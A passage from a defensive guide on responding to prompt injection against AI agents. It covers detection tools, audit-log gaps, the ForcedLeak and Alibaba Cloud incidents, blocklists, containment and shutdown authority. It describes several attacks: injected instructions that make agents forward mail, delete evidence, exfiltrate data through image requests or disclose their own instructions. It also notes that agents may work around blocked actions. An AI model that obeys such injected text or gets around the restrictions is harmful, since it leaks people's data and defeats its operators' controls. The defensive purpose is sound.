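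Jia and colleagues tested PromptLocate on seven language tasks, such as spotting spam, using each as both the user's task and the attacker's. They tested seven kinds of attack, with 4,900 contaminated texts for each. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap between the located passage and the real one averaged 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the attack. For tool results from the AgentDojo benchmark, it was 0.81 to 0.96. The lowest score came from a simulated Slack workspace, where PromptLocate found 73% of the injected words, but removing the text it located still cut the attack's success from 0.92 to 0.05.

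Another of their experiments is closer to a real investigation. For each of 30 products, they took ten reviews, split an injection across three of them, and then tried to identify those three, which would point to the accounts behind them. With one kind of attack, an ordinary detector that read each review separately missed 69% of the malicious reviews and wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless ones. A detector retrained on fragments missed 32% and wrongly flagged 44%. When PromptLocate used this retrained detector on groups of reviews, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 1%. The attacker's request was the same for every product, so these very good results may not carry over to more varied attacks.

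PromptLocate took about 11 seconds per text on a modest graphics card, which is fast enough for an investigation. It runs only after a document has been flagged, so it can't help with an attack that nobody has noticed. Jia and colleagues also tried eight attacks designed to evade it, and the overlap never fell below 0.86. However, they designed those attacks themselves, and the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that a determined outsider would do better. PromptLocate is also very unlikely to find an injection that contains no instruction. For example, if a model is judging whether a book review is positive, an attacker can add a plausible complaint about the plot that looks like part of the review.

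### Finding the step at which an agent was taken over

An agent may read a hostile text early in a task and act on it several steps later, after reading other things. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point where the attack took over by replaying the agent's next step under different conditions.

Each time a tool returns something, AgentSentry saves the agent's state and records the action the agent is about to take. It then replaces the user's request with a probe that asks the model whether the returned text contains instructions and, if so, which passages contain them. Next it repeats the step with the user's real request but without those passages. If the agent still proposes the same tool call with the same arguments, the user's request is enough to explain the action. If the call disappears, the action depended on the removed passages. AgentSentry never carries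 out the replayed calls.

The main score is the share of replays in which the action appears with the original text, minus the share in which it appears with the cleaned text. Zhang and colleagues ran one replay per condition, so the score was always 0 or 1. AgentSentry raises an alarm if the score is above 0 and the probe also triggered an action that depends on the same passages. Two other rules cover instructions that the agent carries out late and influence that builds up over several tool results.

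In one test, the user wanted to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to read the user's unread mail, forward it and delete the sent message. The probe detected the instruction after the first tool result. The agent then looked up a contact and created the event. Both actions scored 0 because the agent still proposed them with the hostile passage removed. Its next action, an attempt to read the unread mail, scored 1. An investigator with these scores would know that the attack arrived in the first tool result and began to control the agent's actions when it tried to read the mail.

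Zhang and colleagues protected three models with AgentSentry, and none of the 949 attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against any of them. AgentSentry interfered with two to five of 97 harmless tasks, depending on the model. Most of the AgentDojo attacks take effect soon after the agent reads them. In a separate set of 96 attacked workflows, many of them much longer, 11 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry did worse when more steps separated the hostile text from its effect. Those cases are probably also the hardest to trace by hand.

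Zhang and colleagues also wrote 36 attacks aimed at AgentSentry's mechanisms, of which 19 worked on an undefended agent. AgentSentry stopped 17 of those 19, and it located the takeover to within one step in 17. The two attacks that got through presented a false recipient as ordinary contact information. Like PromptLocate, AgentSentry looks for text that contains instructions, so it can miss false information that contains none.

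AgentSentry is designed to run while the agent works, and it raised the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds. An operator could in principle make the same comparison on a recorded session after an incident, if the log contained the agent's full state and every tool result, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Their replays also used settings that remove most of the randomness from the model's output. With normal randomness, an operator would need to replay each condition several times.

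### Gaps in the log

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording it in the customer's audit log. Users could cause this by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, this worked on any file and could also happen by accident. Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August 2025, and told Korman it had no plans to disclose the flaw to customers. heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that Microsoft had informed neither the affected customers nor the public.

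The audit log normally lists such a read as a Copilot interaction and not as ordinary file access, so there was no second entry to reveal the gap. The lack of a log entry before 18 August 2025 is therefore poor evidence that Copilot did not read a file. In the invented case, a flaw like this could have left only five of the 14 sessions in the log without anyone knowing. Korman found the flaw while trying to produce log entries for a product test. Other operators can test for such flaws deliberately by having the assistant open known files in response to varied requests and checking that each read appears in the log.

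Other gaps result from how systems are configured. Microsoft's audit service records interactions with other companies' AI applications only if the customer turns on paid logging, and it keeps those records for 180 days. Some agents don't require users to log in. According to TechInformed, the June playbook includes a search for these agents because investigators may be unable to link their activity to a named person.

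### Keeping the evidence intact

Some containment measures destroy evidence. For an assistant with memory, CoSAI's framework suggests resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. It also calls for responders to make forensic copies before containment, including copies of the retrieval database and the model's weights, and to document who handles them. Resetting the memory without copying it first could erase a hostile note and any record of when it arrived. Deleting an email from every mailbox can also remove the headers that would help trace its sender.

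Copying the assistant's memory takes time, and data may be leaking meanwhile, so it makes sense to start with measures that erase nothing. For example, responders can turn off the assistant's ability to send email, which immediately stops data from leaving by email, and reset the memory after someone has copied it.

Attackers can also have the agent destroy evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the calendar entry included an instruction to delete the sent message. The investigator needs a log that the agent has no permission to change, which would still contain the calls that sent and deleted the message.

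CoSAI recommends AI tools for summarising evidence but warns that attackers can target these tools too. The logs of a prompt injection contain the injection itself, so an investigator who gives them to an assistant with access to the whole company's mail may set off the same attack with wider privileges. CoSAI suggests running such tools in an isolated environment. This limits the damage, but the injected text may still distort the summary, for example by getting the model to describe a malicious email as harmless. A person should therefore read the original passages before anyone relies on the summary.

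### Full prompts and users' privacy

A log of full prompts contains whatever people typed, along with the emails and documents the system added. These may include medical details, salaries and complaints about a manager. The log is a second copy of this private material, which an attacker could steal or a curious colleague could read.

Microsoft deals with this by splitting the records. Its audit log contains identities, times and identifiers for the files and emails that Copilot opened, but not the full text of prompts and responses. As TechInformed explains, investigators have to get the text through separate compliance tools. According to a Microsoft post on one of these tools, investigators also need the right permissions, and the organisation must have switched on the right policies.

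In the invented case, the investigator could use identifiers alone to link the clerk's session to the eleven emails, then retrieve the emails from the mail server. The identifiers would not show what the model wrote, and the investigator might be unable to recover the hostile email if the clerk had permanently deleted it.

One compromise is to keep identifiers for a long time and full text for a shorter period under stricter access, then suspend deletion for the affected sessions as soon as an incident begins. The text may still be deleted before anyone discovers the attack. With a 30-day limit, for example, the text that planted a memory note may be gone before the assistant acts on the note. CoSAI advises operators to set retention periods when they design the system. Operators could keep public web pages that the assistant read for longer, since these usually contain less private information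 than users' messages and attackers often put instructions in them.

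## Blocking the source of the malicious input

Once the investigator at the property management firm has found the hostile email, the firm can stop the assistant from reading that email, all email from the roofing contractor, or all email from outside the firm. A wider block is harder for the attacker to get around, but it also cuts off more legitimate senders.

### How wide to make the block

| What the operator blocks | How | How the attacker gets round it | Who else loses service |
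|---|---|---|---|
| One message or document | Quarantine it and exclude it from the assistant's searches | Sends a reworded copy | Almost nobody |
| A session or account | Suspend it | Opens another account | The user, who may be the victim |
| A sender or domain | Refuse it at the mail server or web proxy | Registers a new domain or posts on a shared site | Everyone who relies on other content from there |
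| A connected tool or data feed | Disconnect it or stop indexing it | Finds another feed that accepts outside text | Every user whose work depends on it |
| A class of content | Strip it out before the model reads the rest | Puts the instruction in a permitted kind of content | People with an honest use for that kind |

To block a single document, the operator needs a way to recognise it when it reappears. A message identifier or a file's digital fingerprint matches only exact copies, so changing one character defeats it. Matching on wording also catches lightly edited copies. In the firm's case, the address that receives the stolen data may be the best thing to match, because the attacker can only replace it with another address they control.

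Blocking an account works best against direct injection, where the person typing is the attacker. CoSAI lists user and IP blocking among its short-term measures. On a free public chatbot, a blocked attacker may be able to open another account in a minute. Account blocking is more effective against an employee, who can't easily get a second staff login. A whole office or mobile network can share one IP address, so blocking it may shut out hundreds of people. After the indirect injection at the property firm, suspending the clerk's account would stop the clerk from working but leave the email in 39 other inboxes.

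Whether a domain block is fair depends on who put the injected text there. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections in Common Crawl. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them on their own sites, across 179 hosts, and blocking those hosts would affect the people responsible. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had posted on 25 shared platforms, such as job adverts and marketplace listings. Blocking those platforms would also cut off every honest advertiser on them. The remaining 1.8% were in visitors' comments and similar posts on 81 hosts.

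Domain blocks also vary a lot in how much they stop. Five of the ten most common templates in the full dataset appeared on at most six hosts and accounted for 4,274 injections, so six blocklist entries would have stopped 28% of all the injections the researchers found. For another template, it would have taken 1,018 entries to stop 1,023 injections, so a signature for the wording would have been far more efficient.

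Disconnecting a whole feed makes sense when hostile text keeps arriving through it and responders cannot separate that text from legitimate content. If attackers are flooding a public feedback form, for example, the operator can stop the assistant from reading submissions until a person has looked at them. In its guidance on language model incidents, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises immediately disabling any plugin that responders suspect is compromised, then replacing any keys it could have reached. Staff cannot use the plugin until the review ends.

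An operator can sometimes remove a class of content with almost no loss of function. HTTP headers carried at least 5,408 of the Common Crawl injections, or 45%. The operator of an assistant that summarises articles could drop all headers before the page reaches the model because the assistant has no use for them, though a coding agent that debugs web servers needs them.

Hidden text on the page itself takes more care to remove, because converting the page to plain text can leave it in. The software has to work out what a human reader would see and discard the rest. Even then, an attacker can switch to visible text, as many on the web already do.

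### The CoSAI playbook as an algorithm

CoSAI's framework contains a playbook for injections that can arrive through several channels. It works as follows:

1. A program scans the user's messages, the retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates. If it finds none, the playbook ends.
2. If it finds one, the responder determines which channel the injection came through.
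3. The response depends on the channel.
   - For user input, the responder temporarily suspends the session and asks a person to review its prompt history.
   - For retrieved content, the responder applies stricter checks to the documents, ranks them again or removes the content.
   - For the agent's configuration, the responder takes the agent offline and starts a security review.
4. In all three cases, the responder sends an alert with the trace to the security operations centre, the team that monitors the organisation's systems.
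5. The responder records the full event in an incident register.

The scope of each block depends on who is exposed. A hostile message typed by a user affects that user's session, so suspending the session is enough at first. A hostile document can affect anyone whose question retrieves it, so suspending one session wouldn't protect the others. A hostile configuration affects everyone who uses the agent. The model also gives the configuration more authority than a web page, so filtering incoming documents wouldn't help.

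Once a person has confirmed that a retrieved document is hostile, removing it from the retrieval store seems better than re-ranking the documents. A retrieval store typically passes on only the passages that score highest for relevance. Re-ranking may push the hostile document below the cut-off for one question, but a differently worded question could bring it back.

The playbook sorts attacks by where the text entered the system, which isn't always where it came from. Suppose a user copies a paragraph from a web page into the chat, and the paragraph contains a hidden instruction. The playbook classifies this as user input, so the responder suspends the user but leaves the page available to everyone else. The person who reviews the prompt history can catch this mistake only by asking where the user got the paragraph. The responder should then follow the branch for retrieved content as well.

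The playbook begins with known templates, so it ends at once if the attack uses new wording. If an operator learns of the attack from its result, as the property firm did, the responder should start at the second step. The playbook has no step for making forensic copies, although the framework elsewhere places this before containment. It also has no steps for searching for other copies of the text or testing that the block works.

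An operator can't load the playbook directly into its security software either. CoSAI presents it alongside CACAO, an OASIS standard for playbooks that people or machines can carry out, but it uses a "decision" step that is not among the CACAO step types listed in the same framework. It also describes its containment actions in words, not commands. Someone has to translate it first, preferably before an incident.

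### Withdrawing the copies already delivered

The Isle of Man centre advises responding to a suspected prompt injection by blocking or removing the malicious document, URL or email and preventing the system from retrieving it again. A mail server filter stops only new messages, so the system could still retrieve a malicious email that has already been delivered.

At the firm, the assistant has not yet read the email in 26 of the 40 inboxes. It tried to send data in 3 of the 14 sessions where it read the email. At the same rate, the other 26 copies would lead to five or six more attempts as staff asked for their morning summaries. The 11 employees whose assistant ignored the email are still at risk too.

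The firm should block new copies first, because more can arrive while it cleans the inboxes. It can then withdraw the email from all 40 inboxes, preferably by moving it to a quarantine that the assistant can't search. This keeps the headers for the investigation and lets the firm restore the email if it turns out to be harmless. The Isle of Man centre also wants containment to be reversible.

The malicious instruction may have spread beyond the original message. An employee who replied to the contractor probably quoted the email, including the white text, and anyone copied in now has the instruction in a message from a colleague. Blocking the contractor's address wouldn't stop that message, so the firm has to search for the instruction in replies, forwarded messages and saved attachments.

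Many assistants copy files from a shared folder into a retrieval store on a schedule. If a responder deletes a malicious document from the store but leaves it in the folder, the next scheduled copy restores it. The responder must remove the original from the folder, or add a rule that keeps it out of the store, before deleting the stored copy.

An injection can also send the agent to another page. In its scan of the web, Google found a page that lured AI readers to a second one, which never finished loading because it streamed endless text. Responders would need to block both pages, since an attacker could link to the second from anywhere.

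### Blocklists and allowlists

An operator can use a blocklist, which lets the assistant read any source except those listed, or an allowlist, which lets it read only those listed. With a blocklist, the operator has to learn of each bad source, usually after it has caused trouble, and an attacker can move to an unlisted address. An allowlist blocks new hostile sites automatically, but it also blocks useful sites that nobody has thought to add.

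The choice between an allowlist and a blocklist depends mostly on how predictable the assistant's work is. An agent that compares prices from twenty suppliers can be restricted to those suppliers' sites. An allowlist doesn't work for a general research assistant, because its users want pages that nobody could name in advance. A blocklist combined with filtering is probably the best option there, although some hostile pages will still get through.

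Allowlists also give attackers a reason to work through an approved source. If the property firm let its assistant read mail only from known suppliers, most strangers could no longer reach it, but an attacker who had taken over the roofing contractor's account could still send the hostile email. Attackers can also get past a list of approved websites if those sites let the public post reviews or comments.

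### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

In 2025, researchers at Noma Security found an attack they called ForcedLeak. It targeted Agentforce, a Salesforce platform for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes how the attack began with a public web form where potential customers enter their details. Salesforce saves each entry in the company's customer database, and an employee may later ask an agent to process it.

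The researchers put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked the agent to process the entry, the agent also collected email addresses from the database and added them to an image request that would send them to an outside server. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, affected any organisation using Agentforce with this form switched on.

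Salesforce's content security policy, an allowlist of the domains from which a web page may load content such as images, should have stopped the last step by blocking requests to unknown servers. But one Salesforce-related domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. In its disclosure, quoted by Salesforce Ben, Noma calls the result "a trusted exfiltration channel".

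The allowlist checked the domain's name, which had not changed, so it could not detect that the name was up for sale. Each entry reflects a judgement about whoever owned the domain when someone added it. An operator therefore needs to renew the domains it owns and regularly check who controls the others. Deleting unused entries is even safer.

In the web form case, a separate mistake was to trust text because it came from the company's own customer database, even though a stranger had written it. An operator can't separate employees' entries from public submissions unless the system records where each field came from. With that record, the operator could let agents read what employees enter but withhold descriptions submitted through the public form. This would inconvenience the sales staff who use those descriptions.

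Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* says Salesforce had recovered the domain and introduced its fixes by 8 September, and that the flaw became public on 25 September. The main fix was a stricter allowlist, which stops agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Customers were also advised to check existing database entries for unusual instructions, because hostile text that arrived before the fix would still be there.

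The fix controlled where data could go, but the public could still write text that agents would read. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security later found more injection flaws, in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, that let attackers extract company data through public forms. Salesforce and Microsoft issued patches.

### Alibaba Cloud and the genuine certificate

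To exploit ForcedLeak, an attacker would have had to buy the trusted domain. In December 2026, a company admitted that hostile instructions had come from its own working service.

A developer was using an AI agent with the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that after about an hour of normal use, calls to several services began to fail. Some returned a 7,153-byte block of English text addressed to the agent. The text contained a request for the computer's login name, an email address, the public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model, task, instructions and tools. *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the text also contained a threat to refuse the agent's request and a promise of access to further requests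 if the agent complied.

The developer had sent none of this text and tried to find its source. A separate program that verified the server's certificate received the same response, and the certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain. The text appeared only when the request contained the official tool's exact identifying string, and small changes to that string produced ordinary errors. An investigator who opened the same address in a browser would probably have seen nothing unusual, so it is worth testing a suspect source with the client the agent uses.

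These checks came from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that its own security measure had returned the prompt. It said that frequent calls from an AI agent had triggered the measure, which blocked the requests as suspected abuse. It promised that "countermeasure information will no longer be returned as prompts". The company did not explain why a single request could also trigger the prompt, and has not said whether it received data from any agent.

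No blocklist would have included Alibaba Cloud, and any allowlist for this agent would have had to include it. Restricting where the agent could send data would not have helped either, because, as Cornelißen reports, the text told the agent to send the details to another path on the same domain. Blocking the domain would have cut the developer off from their own servers and databases.

A narrower block could have worked. A short error code is often enough to indicate that a call failed and why, so software between the tool and the model could pass on the code and discard any long free text that comes with it. The agent would lose some helpful error messages and would probably solve fewer problems without asking for help.

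The Hacker News points out that a valid certificate proves where a response came from, but not that its instructions are safe to follow. Similarly, a mail server can confirm that an email came from the contractor's system, but the check would also succeed if a thief sent it from the contractor's account. An allowlist is a reasonable way to control what an agent may read. Whether the agent acts on the text should depend on what the user asked for, and the developer's queries did not require a login name or a copy of the agent's instructions.

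### When the block does the harm

The block in the Alibaba Cloud case was also questionable. The company's system classified the traffic as suspicious, but the developer described it as an hour of ordinary queries. Alibaba Cloud now says it will use such countermeasures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use.

That standard is too strict for an operator whose data may be leaking. The operator can briefly suspend an account on suspicion if a person reviews the suspension promptly, as in CoSAI's branch for user input. A permanent ban needs much better evidence, including a check that the user wrote the hostile text rather than pasting it from elsewhere. The user also needs a way to reach the reviewer without using the suspended account.

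Automatic blocking especially harms people who write about security. Google illustrates its false positives with teaching material from a GitHub repository. If an operator blocked all of GitHub because of such a page, the operator's developers would lose access to a large amount of ordinary code.

Khodayari and colleagues found text matching their search phrases on 999 hosts in Common Crawl, but manual checks confirmed injections on only 285. A system that blocked every matching host would have blocked the other 714, or 71%, without good reason. Staff investigating an attack are also the most likely to need articles about it. An operator can let them read flagged pages and withhold those pages only from agents that can act on the contents.

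An attacker can exploit automatic blocking to get someone else blocked. To remove a competitor from an AI shopping assistant, someone could post an injection as a customer review on the competitor's website and wait for the assistant's operator to block the site. The injection doesn't have to work, as long as it is detected. An email with a forged sender address could also get the roofing contractor blocked. Khodayari and colleagues found 127 pages with injections in comments and similar posts, which shows that outsiders can already put such text on other people's sites.

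The operator can make this less rewarding by removing the comment and leaving the rest of the page available. If a wider block is necessary, someone should tell the site's owner, who may not know about the comment and can delete it for everyone. The block also needs an expiry date, and someone should check the page again before renewing it. Many injections on the web disappear within months, and a permanent blocklist would keep excluding sites that had already removed them.

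## Restricting the system while the attack is investigated

The property management firm was able to block the hostile email because it had found it. Suppose the assistant tries to send out tenants' bank details again the next morning, in the session of an employee who never received that email. The malicious instruction could be in a shared document, a saved note or a web page, and finding it may take days. Until then, the firm has to assume that another injection will succeed and limit what a compromised assistant could do.

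Microsoft advises "containment before investigation" in its 2026 post on AI incidents. Responders first stop the ongoing harm, for example by disabling a feature or throttling access, and investigate in parallel. Microsoft's own teams try to reduce active harm within the first hour. Over the next 24 hours they look for related cases and extend the measures. They then correct the cause, which can take much longer.

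### From human approval to shutdown

| Restriction | Attack step it interrupts | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval for consequential actions | The harmful action, if the reviewer notices it | Time, and any work the agent did unattended |
| Read-only mode | Sending, changing or deleting | The assistant can prepare work but not finish it |
| Closed outgoing links and image loading | Carrying data out in a web address | Live web pages, pictures and clickable links |
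| Disconnected data sources | Collecting private data | Answers that depend on those sources |
| Revoked credentials | Any use of the connected accounts | Everything that runs on those keys |
| Return to an earlier version | Exploiting a weakness that a recent change introduced | Recent features and fixes |
| Shutdown | Every further step inside the system | The whole service |

Human approval works only if the reviewer can see what is wrong. A reviewer would probably notice a list of bank details addressed to a stranger but miss a wrong figure in a long report. Approval requests can be rare. In *LivePI* (2026), a two-layer defence sent only 8 of an agent's 899 tool calls to review during a set of ordinary tasks.

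A deceived agent can also keep requesting approval until the reviewer makes a mistake. If a reviewer misses one bad request in ten, 20 requests give the attacker an 88% chance of at least one approval. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated a reviewer with about this error rate. With no other defence, a fully compromised agent got a severe action approved in 92.6% of episodes, and in all of them once the simulation included reviewer fatigue. The paper recommends a cap on requests, after which the software automatically refuses any more. In the one-in-ten example, a cap of three reduces the attacker's chance to 27%. The reviewer's behaviour in the simulation is an assumption, but Syed and colleagues also list approval fatigue among the known problems of human oversight.

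Read-only mode removes the tools that send, change or delete data. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests it when an agent is misusing its tools. The firm's assistant could still summarise mail and draft replies, which staff would send themselves. However, an agent that can open web pages can still leak data in read-only mode by putting the data in the web address it requests.

Disabling outgoing links and image loading prevents an attack from leaking data through them. GitHub turned off image rendering in its Copilot Chat assistant on 14 August 2025 to stop such a leak, according to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*. Red Hot Cyber reports that Microsoft removed clickable links from the diagrams its own Copilot draws. Both products kept their other functions.

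OpenAI offers a broader version as an optional ChatGPT setting, announced in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). With the setting on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It can't download files or show images from the web, and its research and agent modes are off. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, explains that the setting targets the final stage of data theft. Users can still upload files, and an instruction hidden in one can still make the answer wrong. In company workspaces, the setting doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so an administrator has to decide which ones to leave on. OpenAI advises against allowing even a trusted app to write anything an outsider might see.

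Disconnecting a data source can protect the data in it as well as keep hostile text out. If the firm cuts the assistant off from the tenant database, an attacker can no longer use an injection from any source to collect bank details there. Staff would then have to look up tenants by hand. Any details the assistant has already copied into its memory or a conversation would remain exposed.

Revoking credentials cancels the keys an agent uses to log in to other services. Unlike read-only mode, it also works against an attacker who has copied a key and is using it from another computer. The agent may have given sub-agents keys with narrower permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a design in which revoking a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it. In systems that don't do this, responders have to find and cancel each derived credential. Any other software that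 shares a revoked key will also stop working.

Rolling back to an earlier version helps if a new system prompt or model update caused the problem. It doesn't help against a hostile document, because the older version will read it too, and an older model may be easier to deceive. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that replacing the model may not end an incident, since the compromise could be in a plugin, a startup prompt or the agent's memory.

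A shutdown has to include scheduled jobs, or a message the agent queued an hour earlier may still go out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, therefore advises freezing queues as well as revoking credentials and blocking outgoing traffic, though these steps cannot recover data that has already left the system.

### CoSAI's measures by type of system

The options depend on what the system contains. CoSAI matches short-term measures to five designs.

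| System | Containment measures |
|---|---|
| Plain model | Validate input, reduce temperature, filter content |
| Model with memory | Reset memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history |
| Model with retrieval | Quarantine data sources, validate retrieved results |
| Agent | Disable tools, strengthen authorisation, check that each permission is necessary |
| Agent with retrieval | Combine these measures, with attention to the interfaces between components |

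A plain model has no tools to disable, so its row lists mostly filters, which have the error rates described earlier. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, makes behaviour more predictable, but I doubt it does much against injection. If the model's most likely response to a hostile text is to follow its instructions, less randomness will make it do so more consistently.

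The measures in the agent row offer the most protection for the least effort, because a disabled tool stays disabled whatever the model reads. The firm's assistant is an agent with memory, so the firm needs the measures in both the agent and memory rows.

### Enforced limits and instructions in the prompt

The quickest restriction to apply is a new line in the system prompt, such as an instruction never to email bank details outside the firm. But the model processes this line in the same context as the attacker's text, which may convince it that an exception applies. With an enforced limit, ordinary software checks each tool call the model proposes against a rule before the call runs. If the rule forbids outside recipients, the software blocks any email to one, even if the model has been completely deceived, because the check doesn't consider the model's reasons for the call.

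Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, compared a prompt instruction with an enforced rule on an agent that summarised documents and emailed the summaries. A hostile document told the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outsider as part of a supposedly mandatory compliance audit. The attack succeeded in all five trials when the prompt told the agent not to leak data, and in none of five when a rule was enforced. The agent still completed every harmless task under the enforced rule. The test used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and dated model.

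Newer models follow added instructions more reliably. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of test episodes when its prompt didn't include the policy, and in 13 to 15% when it did. Adding the policy takes a few minutes and greatly reduces violations, but it doesn't prevent all of them.

Aljumaily and colleagues tested prompt warnings and enforced checks on two small open models. A warning in the prompt reduced the share of attacks that the first model followed from 67% to only 65%, and the second from 86% to 55%. With the strictest enforced check, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the check let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. Marking outside text and adding a detector stopped every attack on the second model. However, these attacks didn't adapt to the defence, and a detector is much more vulnerable to attackers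 who do.

An enforced rule can still let attacks through if it is worded too loosely. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 ways of achieving a forbidden effect, such as adding an extra recipient to a permitted email. A rule that checked only the tool's name would have allowed 27 of them, and a simple check of the arguments would have allowed 18. A more careful check allowed 6, and one tied to the user's specific task allowed 1. A responder writing a rule in the first hour will probably produce something like the simple check, so it is safer to disable the whole email tool at first and work out exceptions later.

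### What restrictions cost in completed tasks

Palumbo and colleagues also measured this trade-off with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace benchmark. All the agents in the table received the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

| Added restriction | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
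| Only the tools that the request seems to need | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Rules on what the user asked for and where each target came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted text, and no disclosure to unauthorised recipients | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The tool list prevented most of the successful attacks and lowered the task completion rate by about ten percentage points. The strictest policy, which resembles an automatic read-only mode, lowered it by another 40 points and prevented few further attacks. A firm that is leaking bank details may accept that drop for an afternoon, but probably not for a month.

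Current models lose fewer tasks when they are restricted to a list of permitted tools. In *Sapien*, a study from Google, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on the same 97 tasks. A model drew up each list from the user's request before the agent had read any outside text, so an attacker could not influence it. The agents completed at most two fewer tasks with the list than without it. Tiffany and colleagues then assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The list ruled out 83 to 87% of 949 attacks. The Sapien system, which also restricts the order of calls and their arguments, ruled out 93 to 95%, but the agents completed one to five fewer tasks with it.

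On Toolathlon, a benchmark of much longer tasks, the list ruled out only 32% of attacks and Sapien 65%, both with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attacks there used the same tools as the user's task. An assistant that answers tenants needs to send email, so a list of tools can't protect it from an instruction to email the wrong thing. Most of the attacks that Sapien didn't rule out depended on the meaning of the content, such as a false statement in a file the agent was allowed to write.

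A strict policy can stop even a current model from completing many tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) simulated a worst case in which part of the agent received the attacker's instruction as its own task. With enforced policies, Claude Opus 4.7 resisted all 735 injections but completed only 351 of the users' tasks. Without the policies, it resisted 425 injections and completed 523 tasks.

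An operator can estimate in advance how much a restriction will disrupt normal work by checking which common tasks need the restricted function. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a strict security policy caused a coding agent to fail more tasks, and 83.5% of the extra failures were on the 32 tasks whose standard solution the policy broke. On two tasks that the study examined closely, the median cost per run roughly tripled, mostly because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling blocked tools from source. Responders should watch what an agent does after an action is blocked, since a deceived agent may also look for ways around the restriction.

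### Choosing a level

An attacker can do only as much damage as the agent's privileges allow. David C equates the worst case with giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. An assistant that only searches a public help page can probably stay online during an investigation, but one that can pay invoices should lose that ability within minutes.

An operator can restrict actions that are hard to undo, such as sending payments or emails, on weak evidence of an attack. It can wait for better evidence before restricting actions that staff can easily reverse, such as changing a calendar entry. Stopping an agent can also do irreversible harm if people depend on it, for example to schedule urgent hospital appointments, so the operator needs a manual procedure ready before turning the agent off.

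When a system has many users, leaving it running exposes more people to the attack, but shutting it down takes the service away from more people. The Isle of Man centre suggests limiting the feature to a smaller group until responders understand the incident. That group should be people who need the assistant most and can check its work.

When the diagnosis is uncertain, the restriction has to be wider. If the firm knows that every attempt used email, it can disable that one tool, but if it knows only that data is leaving, it has to close every outgoing route. For a compromise whose trigger and location are both unknown, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends starting with severe measures: revoking the agents' credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, making shared storage read-only and isolating the affected machines.

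In the firm's case, I would turn off outgoing email and web requests for everyone and disconnect the tenant database, but keep the summaries. Staff would need a warning that a summary might be wrong.

### Who decides, and when to lift a restriction

CoSAI's example plan makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. An engineer carries it out, the legal team advises, and the communications team is told. Microsoft adds that the commander doesn't need to be the deepest technical expert, as long as everyone knows who has the authority to decide. An incident plan should also name a deputy for nights and holidays. A few hours of read-only mode do little harm, so it makes sense to let the engineer on duty impose the milder restrictions alone and report afterwards. Revoking shared credentials or shutting down the service can wait for the commander's decision if the commander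 can be reached within minutes.

An order to stop an agent must not go through the agent itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An attacker could use such a stop command to cause an outage or destroy evidence. The paper concludes that a stop has to rely on controls the agent cannot alter or bypass. In practice, that means an administrator's console with its own login.

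Each restriction needs its own condition for ending:

- Approval and read-only mode can end when responders have removed the hostile text and repeated attempts at the same attack fail on a test copy.
- Links and images can return when developers have closed the route by which data left.
- A data source can return when someone has checked its contents and the agent's access to it.
- Revoked keys should never return. The operator issues new ones, preferably with fewer permissions.
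- The newer version can return when developers have found and corrected the change that caused the problem.
- A shutdown can end when the operator knows how the attack worked, or can run the service under restrictions that would contain it.

Lifting restrictions on one person's account may require a human decision. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a company security system in which users can lift some restrictions by passing an identity check or similar challenge. Others stay until the security team has decided, possibly after interviewing the user and their manager.

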